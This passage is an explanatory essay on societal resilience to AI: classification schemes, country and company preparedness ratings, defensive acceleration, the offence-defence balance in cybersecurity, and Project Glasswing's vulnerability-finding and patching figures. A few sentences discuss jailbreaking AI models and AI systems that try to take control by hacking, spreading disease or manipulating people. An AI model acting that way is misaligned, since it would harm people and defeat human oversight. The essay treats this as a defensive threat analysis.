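| Recover | Stockpile vaccines and antibiotics | Send corrections to people who may have seen the fake |
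| Adapt | Strengthen international rules on biosecurity | Make people legally liable for undisclosed fakes |

Scientists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In DNA screening, the seller compares each order with genetic sequences known to be dangerous and can refuse to supply a match. Like the other examples, screening was developed for risks that don't require AI. Bengio and colleagues note that the four functions overlap and that one measure can serve several of them.

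Their report defines resilience in two ways. The main text includes the ability to resist shocks, but the glossary includes only absorbing, adapting to and recovering from them. The difference is probably an oversight, but it would matter to anyone sorting projects. Under the glossary's definition, DNA screening and media literacy lessons wouldn't count as resilience, because they work before any shock occurs.

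The scheme also does not require AI capabilities to stay fixed. Under "resist", Bengio and colleagues include outside audits that flag risks before a developer deploys a system. If the developer responds to an audit by retraining the model or delaying its release, Bernardi and colleagues would call that response capability-modifying, and most people would call it ordinary AI safety work. Someone adding up spending on "resilience" and "technical safety" could easily count the same audit twice.

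### The same measures in three schemes

An older scheme, from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), uses "resilience" much more narrowly. It divides protection into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely. Response stops it from becoming a severe global catastrophe. Resilience stops a severe global catastrophe from causing human extinction, for example because some people live in remote places or have several years of stored food.

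The three layers correspond to three factors in a calculation:

chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction

Halving any one factor halves the chance of extinction, however large that factor is. Money is therefore best spent where a given proportional reduction costs least. If the first projects in each layer are the cheapest, it makes sense to divide a budget among all three layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually recommend. They also warn about conditions that weaken the layers without causing extinction themselves, such as bad global governance.

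Four measures show how the schemes differ. Bengio and colleagues classified all four themselves, but some entries in the other columns come from applying the schemes' definitions.

| Measure | Bengio and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Resist | Avoidance | Prevention |
| Human review of AI decisions | Absorb | Defence | Prevention or response |
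| Legal liability | Adapt | Avoidance, sometimes remedy | Prevention |
| Offline backups | Recover | Remedy | Response |

In all three schemes, DNA screening works by keeping a would-be attacker from getting something they need. Bengio and colleagues call it resilience, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put it in a different layer from resilience.

The sources disagree about which problem human review addresses. Bengio and colleagues imagine a person keeping a service going when an AI system fails. Bernardi and colleagues treat the lack of human oversight as the harm itself, so requiring a human to approve important decisions is a defence against it.

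These are different jobs with the same name. A bank employee who checks every loan refusal before it goes out needs time and enough information to disagree. A controller who takes over when an automated power grid fails needs to have practised running it by hand. An organisation can easily have one without the other. It can also appear to have both while having neither, because people tend to accept an automated system's recommendations without looking closely.

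Bengio and colleagues put legal liability under "adapt" because a new law changes how society works from then on. For Bernardi and colleagues, liability is mainly avoidance because it deters people from making the fake, though any compensation is a remedy. If the law instead makes AI developers liable, they may change their models to avoid being sued, which isn't adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. "Legal liability" is therefore too vague to classify until someone specifies who would be liable and for what.

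Backups are the easiest case to classify. They limit the damage after an attack, which is both recovery and remedy. They might also prevent some attacks, since a victim with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom. If enough organisations had them, ransomware would earn less and some criminals might give it up.

The scheme from Bernardi and colleagues has an advantage for spotting neglected work because it makes people name a particular use and harm. The fourfold scheme is easier to apply when there is no attacker, such as when an AI system breaks down, but it fits slow changes less well. If AI gradually replaces clerical workers over fifteen years, there is no obvious moment when the shock ends and recovery begins.

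### Rating a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how prepared a society is, which none of these schemes does. AI developers test what a model can do, but the risk also depends on where people use it. A model that helps with cyberattacks is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run outdated software.

Gandhi and colleagues borrow their method from research on natural disasters. They define a few broad qualities that nobody can observe directly, then choose measurable indicators to stand in for them. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering immediately afterwards. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make harm less likely or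 less severe, including lasting changes to how society works.

These categories are hard to separate. Gandhi and colleagues use hospital beds per person as an indicator of vulnerability, although the same beds would help a country cope with an attack. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. That definition would have removed the overlap, but they thought such harm would be too difficult to measure.

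Their prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They tried it on Australia, using public data. Several of the figures come from the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for disease outbreaks.

| Category | Indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 (average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: 4.6) |
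| Vulnerability | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births, as a sign of general health | 3.2 (OECD average: 4.0) |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyberattack | 30.5% (OECD average: 19.5%) |
| Coping capacity | Disease surveillance and reporting | 82.2%, second in the world |
| Coping capacity | Health supply chain, including stockpiles | 61.1%, fifteenth |
| Coping capacity | Software developers on GitHub, as a sign of how many cybersecurity professionals there are | 1.8 million, nineteenth |
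| Adaptive capacity | Oversight of research that could be misused | 50%, second |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% |

From these and other figures, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles, training for chemical and biological attacks, screening of dangerous purchases and government cybersecurity. They didn't calculate an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no results from other countries to compare with, so they couldn't say whether Australia was prepared.

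Rankings don't solve this problem, because a country can rank near the top and still lack a basic protection. Australia came second in the world for oversight of research that could be misused, with a score of 50%, but according to the index it didn't require sellers to screen synthetic DNA.

Some indicators are also weak substitutes for what they are supposed to measure. Most people who write code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, don't work in security. A high rate of reported cyberattacks could mean that businesses are easy to attack or that they are good at noticing attacks. The results also include a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, a grade another team might struggle to reproduce. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as provisional and say that future work should justify it.

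Even with good indicators, assessing each sector separately can mislead. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media at the same time and cost more than A$1 billion. Counting Australian security specialists wouldn't have revealed that so many organisations depended on the same foreign supplier.

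Gandhi and colleagues hope that developers will use such assessments to choose safeguards, for instance by making a model refuse more requests in countries where cyber defences are poor. This could work for models on a developer's own servers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can copy across a border. It would also make the model less useful to people in less prepared countries, perhaps including those trying to improve the defences there. The framework may be more useful to governments, which can act on a list of weaknesses at home even without an overall score.

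### Rating a company

In August 2026, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They ask how a company's decisions affect society's ability to cope, whereas Gandhi and colleagues ask how well a society would cope with what companies release. The paper covers companies that deploy AI agents (AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks), whether or not the company trains the underlying models.

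They started from the high-priority recommendations in a risk-management guide by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They sorted these by whether each mainly affects background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, then grouped them into indicators. Because the guide had little on vulnerability or lasting social change, they added one indicator for each, bringing the total to sixteen.

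| Category | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely customers use the agents; how much the agents may do without approval; whether the company presents them as workers rather than tools; limits on permitted uses |
| Coping capacity | Ways to stop an agent quickly; logs of what agents do; sending risky decisions to a human; repairing or compensating for errors |
| Adaptive capacity | Giving each agent an identity and limited permissions; reporting incidents publicly; rewarding outsiders who find flaws; setting risk thresholds in advance; testing capabilities; letting outside experts attack the system |
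| Adaptive capacity (lasting social change) | Providing AI tools for defence; giving customers tools to govern their own agents |

Simons and colleagues tried out the indicators by searching 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. They found strong coverage of agent identities, capability testing, logging and defensive security products, but weak coverage of emergency shutdowns, compensation for harmed people and public reporting of incidents. Microsoft also promotes its agents as "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues count as adding to society's vulnerability.

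The researchers suggest a commercial explanation. Microsoft's coverage was good where resilience fits its product strategy and poor where a firm commitment might cost it money. That is plausible, and other companies have the same incentives, but the study covered only Microsoft, and the researchers don't claim to have shown a pattern.

Simons and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have internal commitments it doesn't publish, and that its published commitments may mean little in practice. Their results also show that counting passages would be a poor way to score companies. Risk thresholds had the most matches, 25, but Microsoft's policy for models at the critical level is further review and mitigation, not a ban on deployment. Repairing errors had 15 matches, one of the highest counts, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not compensating people.

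Some of the judgments are debatable too. Simons and colleagues write that the documents didn't discuss rapid intervention, but their detailed results under that heading list automated containment and checks that stop risky actions. They propose having other people independently code the same documents to measure agreement. They would also like to test whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does, the ratings describe company policy, and it is unknown how well they measure resilience.

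Most of the sixteen indicators fall outside societal adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. How widely customers use an agent is diffusion, which their definition holds fixed. Permissions and limits on use change what the agent can do or who can use it. A company could do well on most of the indicators by designing its product carefully, without doing anything for people who aren't its customers. Free defensive tools and compensation for victims are clearer examples of adaptation.

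The company version helps answer one common objection to resilience, which is that the word lets companies pass responsibility to everyone else and tell them to adjust. Simons and colleagues looked for this and found that Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses often left customers responsible for deploying agents safely. Microsoft's tools for customers to monitor their agents make that responsibility easier to meet but don't remove it.

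### Evidence that the measures work

Bengio and colleagues report that there is little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are in an AI context. Some measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. Research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that resilience measures can make societies less vulnerable when technology fails and help them recover.

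How much of that older evidence applies to AI depends on the measure. Backup generators work the same way whatever caused the power cut, and antibiotics treat a bacterial infection whether or not the attacker had help from a chatbot. But software that detects fake images has to recognise the output of AI systems that keep improving, so a good result from two years ago is weak evidence that it works today. In general, the older evidence should apply best to measures that act after the harm has taken a familiar form. Those measures can still fail if AI changes the size or type of the harm. A stockpile may not include a treatment for a new pathogen, and a repair team that can handle one hacked power station may not be able to handle twenty.

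Phishing offers some of the most useful evidence, because researchers can send harmless test emails to real employees. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a large, long-running experiment in a single organisation. It tested embedded training, in which an employer sends simulated phishing emails during normal work and instructs the people who fall for them. This training, as companies commonly run it, wasn't effective and could have negative side effects, but warnings about suspicious emails helped.

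Bernardi and colleagues suggest both warnings and training, but this evidence supports warnings much more strongly. It isn't clear why training would backfire, though repeated exercises may make people overconfident. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), examined which parts of embedded training account for its effect. It also tested different timing and rewards, and asked employees what they thought of the practice. This is more useful than asking whether "training" works, since two programmes with the same name may have little in common.

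*Phishing in Organizations* also found that employees could protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. The organisation could use the reports to detect phishing, and the extra work stayed manageable. This can succeed even if most people notice nothing. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting a phishing email, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. With 20 recipients, it is about 64%.

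AI may weaken this defence. Heiding and colleagues showed experimentally that AI systems can research people and write each of them a personal message. If 100 employees receive 100 different emails, a report about one may not help anyone recognise the rest. The organisation could still look for features the emails share, such as a link to the same website. The 2021 result is encouraging, but someone should repeat that 2021 experiment with personalised emails before organisations rely on it.

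A useful test of DNA screening software would report false alarms and what staff did about flagged orders, as well as the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous orders that the software flags. False alarms matter because dangerous orders are presumably very rare. If ten of a million orders a year were dangerous, software that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to find the nine dangerous orders among these, and they might start approving flagged orders without much thought. The benefit of screening also depends on how many sellers do it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that Australia could try AI-informed updates to screening software, but requiring sellers to screen at all would be a more basic step.

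Researchers can overestimate the value of media literacy lessons if they test only whether people reject fake videos. People who reject more fakes after a course may have learned to recognise them, or they may have become suspicious of everything, in which case they will reject more real videos too. A fair test therefore has to include plenty of real material, especially since general distrust is one of the harms in the election example from Bernardi and colleagues. Labels on AI-generated content need a similar check, since people may assume that anything without a label is genuine. Bengio and colleagues add that results may depend on language, wealth and location, so a course that works in one country may need to be tested again elsewhere.

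Some arguments for resilience rest on calculations that assume resilience measures work. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could give countries and companies a competitive advantage, because accidents and misuse take away some of AI's benefits. In Jackson's illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs from such incidents eventually overtakes it.

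Resilience matters more when AI does more damage, as Jackson agrees. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of $100 billion a year and causes $90 billion of damage. The leader gains $10 billion a year. A follower that starts two years later but suffers 5% less damage gains $14.5 billion a year, and its total gains overtake the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started. If the damage is only $20 billion a year, the annual gains are $80 billion and $81 billion, and catching up takes 162 years. But the 5% is an assumption, and a country would still have to find measures that achieve it and cost less than they save.

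Better evidence will have to come partly from incident records. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. These reports could show which harms are common enough to justify a trial. Surveys are a weaker substitute, because people can believe their country is prepared when it isn't. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which 409 people from 57 countries rated how prepared their country was for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also recommend small trials before wider use, which are feasible for warnings, labels and lessons. For measures such as vaccine stockpiles, which protect against rare disasters, researchers will mostly have to rely on drills and on how well similar measures worked in past emergencies.

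## Defensive technology and the time it needs

Spam filters, DNA screening and vaccines all had to be invented, and a defence does much less good if it arrives after the attack. Several writers have therefore argued that the order in which technologies appear matters, and that society should try to get the protective ones first.

### Speeding up and slowing down

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. He proposed slowing down technologies that make a catastrophe more likely and speeding up those that make one less likely. His proposal doesn't require stopping any technology for good. If a cheap way of making viruses and a vaccine against most viruses will both exist within thirty years, it still matters a great deal which comes first.

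Jonas Sandbrink, Anders Sandberg, Allan Dafoe and others later restated the idea. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a blog post on what makes a technology defensive, they suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and prioritizing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technology makes a dangerous technology safer, as refusal training does for an AI model. Substitute technology does the same job with less danger, like a taser in place of a gun. Defensive technology protects people from the dangerous technology without changing it.

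In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added the political condition that technology should make people safer without giving more power to a central authority, because the authority may itself become the danger. He called his version defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", after "effective accelerationism", which favours faster technological progress in general. CryptoSlate quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets social network users attach corrections to misleading posts.

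A year later, Buterin (2025) replied in *d/acc* to the criticism he found most compelling, which came from AI safety researchers. They said that accelerating defence would be a fine plan if we had fifty years, but superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to do that, and suggested two.

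One is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI systems that cause damage. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. The other is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

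| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Technologies that make catastrophe less likely | Technologies that make it more likely |
| Sandbrink and co-authors | Defensive, safety and substitute technologies | Technologies that increase risk |
| Buterin, 2023 | Defences that don't concentrate power | Risky forms of superintelligence, with no specific plan |
| Buterin, 2025 | The same defences | Dangerous AI, through liability and, in an emergency, a cut in computing power |

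Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation from capability-modifying interventions, and Buterin's additions include one of each. Making the owners of hacked equipment liable is adaptation, because it gives them a reason to secure their machines without changing the AI. Cutting computing power is capability-modifying. Buterin regards both as temporary measures that give the defences time to develop, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

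He also points out that many of these defences have no obvious business model. A company can't charge for an open-source vaccine the way it charges for a patented one, so speeding up defence will often mean finding someone else to pay for it.

### Three definitions and four technologies

Deciding what to speed up requires a definition of "defensive", and the sources suggest three. Buterin looks for technology that works better for protecting things than for destroying them. The scheme from Sandbrink and co-authors suggests technology that reduces the risk from another technology without modifying it. *Beyond Defensive Technology* proposes technology that preserves the status quo by preventing, detecting or reversing unwanted changes. This last definition includes fire sprinklers, which protect a building whether or not the fire was deliberate.

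| | Favours defenders | Reduces another technology's risk without modifying it | Preserves the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile missile | Usually, though it can make starting a war safer | Yes | Yes, when it works |
| Encryption | Usually | Yes | Depends on whose data it locks |
| Vulnerability finder | Depends on who acts first | Depends on which technology is the dangerous one | Depends on who acts first |
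| Air filter | Yes | Only for engineered germs | Mostly |

An anti-missile missile destroys incoming missiles without changing how anyone builds them, so it easily meets the second definition. It may not favour defenders, though, because a country that trusts its missile shield may be more willing to start a war, and a rival may attack before the shield is ready. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes the same point about bunkers.

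Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It takes little computing power to use and is hard to break, which gives an advantage to anyone with data to protect, including people who trade images of child abuse. Hospitals use encryption to keep records private, but attackers can also use it in ransomware to lock a hospital's files and shut the hospital down.

A vulnerability finder is a program that searches software for security flaws. It protects nobody until someone fixes the flaws it finds, and an attacker can use the same flaws to break in. Under the second definition, its classification depends on which technology is considered dangerous. If it is a criminal's AI model, finding and fixing flaws is defensive, because it does not change the model. If it is the flawed software, the finder is a safety technology, because fixing the flaws modifies that software.

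An air filter fits the first definition best, because it is hard to hurt anyone with one. It fits the second only partly, because it also protects against ordinary flu, which isn't a technology. The third definition covers flu, but filters good enough to end the usual winter wave of colds would improve on the status quo rather than preserve it.

The second definition is probably the most useful for sorting research, because it requires people to name the technology they are worried about and fits the condition that adaptation holds AI capabilities fixed. It doesn't show whether a project will do any good, though. Judging that means predicting who will use the result and how, which the first definition requires.

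### Defending a tyrant

A technology that preserves the status quo does so even when the status quo is bad. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models harder to jailbreak, meaning harder to trick into breaking their rules, which most people in AI safety consider clearly defensive. But a dictator could install AI models on every computer in the country to watch what people read and delete dissent. The better the research, the harder it would be for citizens planning a revolt to trick those models. Similarly, a tool that predicts unrest might help a government prevent a riot or arrest the organisers of a peaceful protest.

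Changing the definition doesn't remove the problem, because "defender" and "risk" both depend on whose interests count. To the dictator, the citizens' jailbreaks are the dangerous technology and the robust model reduces the risk.

Buterin's condition that defences shouldn't concentrate power is a partial answer, since it would rule out a centrally run surveillance system. But it can't stop a government from copying a published method that researchers developed for something else. Decentralization also has drawbacks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that decentralized AI, which Buterin favours, could let people train dangerous models out of regulators' reach.

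According to the blog post, most defensive technology should still do more good than harm, because people agree on much of what deserves protection, and nearly everyone wants fewer fires and pandemics. The objection is much stronger against tools that protect a political order than against tools that protect buildings or people's health. A funder could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence about who is likely to use a monitoring system than about who is likely to use an air filter.

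### Why one tool serves both sides

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a domain. In cybersecurity, attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to deal with every serious flaw. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders have to write a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) and get it onto every affected machine. However, defenders can often see the source code, they can look for flaws before releasing a program, and a fix protects every user who installs it.

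A better vulnerability finder makes searching easier for both attackers and defenders, so its effect on the balance between them depends on how many flaws defenders fix. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new AI model finds 80 of them. If defenders fix all 80, attackers with the same model find nothing, assuming it finds the same flaws each time. If it instead finds a random 80% of the flaws present, attackers find 16 of the remaining 20. If defenders fix only 10, attackers find 70 flaws in the first case and 72 in the second. Access to the same tool as attackers therefore helps defenders greatly only if they fix most of what they find.

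Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws. This makes it more valuable to search for flaws early and more dangerous to leave a backlog of known ones unfixed.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders benefit most if they have a new capability before attackers do. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

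Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responded to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she thinks falling costs would defeat permanent restrictions. If nuclear bombs likewise got cheaper and needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

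Even without that problem, restricting nuclear weapons required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The restrictions were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

Toner describes two ways to get more time. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by waiting to release open-weight models. Researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that preparation starts sooner.

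Suppose defenders have a six-month buffer, meaning that they get a capability six months before attackers do. They need one month to find the flaws in their software, two to write patches and five to install them. That takes eight months, so for the last two, attackers have the capability while some machines are still vulnerable.

exposure = time to find + time to write + time to install − buffer

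If the result is negative, there is no exposure. All figures in the table are in months.

| | Find | Write | Install | Buffer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Instant flaw-finding | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Faster installation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Shorter buffer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Shorter buffer, faster installation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Cutting installation from five months to two removes the exposure with a month to spare. A perfect vulnerability finder saves only one month, because finding flaws was already the quickest step. A forecast can help with installation before the new model exists, because a hospital can set up automatic updates without knowing which flaws they will fix.

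In the calculation, everyone stays vulnerable until the last machine is patched. If users install patches at a steady rate, three fifths of them will be protected when the buffer ends, and the rest will be protected over the following two months. But the slowest users may matter most, since a power station can't restart its computers as easily as an office can.

A more serious problem is that attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. In Lee's experiments, an open-weight model built attacks on Firefox from patches. If attackers can do this with models they already have, the exposure in the example starts when the patches appear in month three. It then lasts five months with slow installation and two with fast, however long the buffer is. Fast installation is still the best remedy, but it no longer removes the exposure.

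Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive together, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts that the approach works for AI systems that try to take control themselves. Buterin is more hopeful, because such a system would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he thinks defences exist or could exist against each. His list is useful, but the timing supports Toner's doubt, because when the most advanced system is itself the attacker, it has the new capability at least as early as the defenders do, which leaves no buffer.

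### Four to seven months

According to AISI, the British government institute, leading open-weight models now lag the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, reached a similar result. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with a closed model from February 2026 on cyber skills and with one from December 2025 overall. By that measure, the lag was about two months shorter on cyber skills than overall.

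With a buffer of four to seven months, the eight-month process in the example leaves one to four months of exposure, while the five-month process leaves at most one month.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and outscored Anthropic's Fable 5. Its developer, Z.AI, had trained it specifically on such tasks, so the score may overstate its ability to find new flaws.

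Z.AI withheld the weights for two weeks in a staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but in the example it would shorten the exposure by only half a month.

These estimates compare whole models, but some flaws can be found without the best one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already use other means to find many of the same bugs as Anthropic's most advanced model. Attackers could therefore find those flaws before models that capable become widely available.

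### Early access for defenders

The largest test of the buffer so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

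Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The newer model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

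In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But the company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, the first open-weight model with that capability arrived less than three months after the announcement.

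An access programme limits diffusion by keeping the model from the public, and contributes to adaptation by helping the partners fix their software. It conflicts with Buterin's ideal because one company decides which defenders get help. A small software project in a country without any partners gets nothing from the head start unless someone else fixes the software it depends on. Releasing the weights openly would make the model available to that project, but also to everyone who wants to attack it.

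Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such capabilities from attackers. That would be a reason to use early access quickly and to widen it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another programme for security professionals into three tiers of access.

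### Flaws found and flaws patched

Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
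| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic skipped the outside review stage for 3,225 of the reports and sent them straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Many flaws that the firms had confirmed were still unreported.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why the counts differ. The 217 includes only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger lists as "fixed", while the higher count includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The higher count is the better measure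 of how much safer software has become. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% "true positives" doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers only the flaws that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't think worth fixing.

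An analysis that VulnCheck cites, and Cornelißen repeats, suggests that the model also overrates the severity of flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who gets ten "critical" reports and finds that five are minor may start reading all of them more slowly.

VulnCheck also questions how dangerous the flaws are, because it found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue. But a successful programme would produce a similarly low number, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers learned about them. The figures also leave out the thousands of flaws that aren't public yet.

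Both companies have a commercial interest, as does Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller scanning service. That service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainer could check, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. This suggests that careful reports get flaws fixed, though nobody has shown that the same care is possible for tens of thousands of flaws.

The open-source count probably makes the whole effort look slower than it is, because outsiders can't see how many flaws the partners have fixed in their own products. Companies that own their code also seem to move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies employ the people who fix the code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Several open-source maintainers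 asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably covers the ones that were quick to fix. The buffer calculation therefore shouldn't use two weeks as the time to write all the patches.

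If the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos arrived in late August, defenders had a little under five months. Two months after that, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still unpatched. More money for vulnerability finders would do little to get these flaws patched. Paying maintainers, or people who can check reports and write patches for them, would probably help more. Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports.

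### Shorter deadlines and faster installation

People who find a software flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and wait, traditionally up to 90 days, before publishing the details. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. The 90-day limit was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw for months, which Anthropic no longer believes.

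A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, because secrecy then protects users less, and users who know about the flaw can at least take precautions. But it puts pressure on maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Anthropic will include a patch or a temporary remedy where it can, and negotiate a longer deadline for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

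The company will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. This gives users who are slow to install patches less time. If AI models can already work out the flaw from the patch, the extra 15 days were protecting fewer people than before, though they may still have hindered attackers with weaker tools.

Installation is the longest step in the invented example, and the public figures on Glasswing don't measure it. A flaw counts as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if no hospital has installed it. Anyone judging whether the buffer was long enough would need to know how many machines remain vulnerable after one, three and six months.

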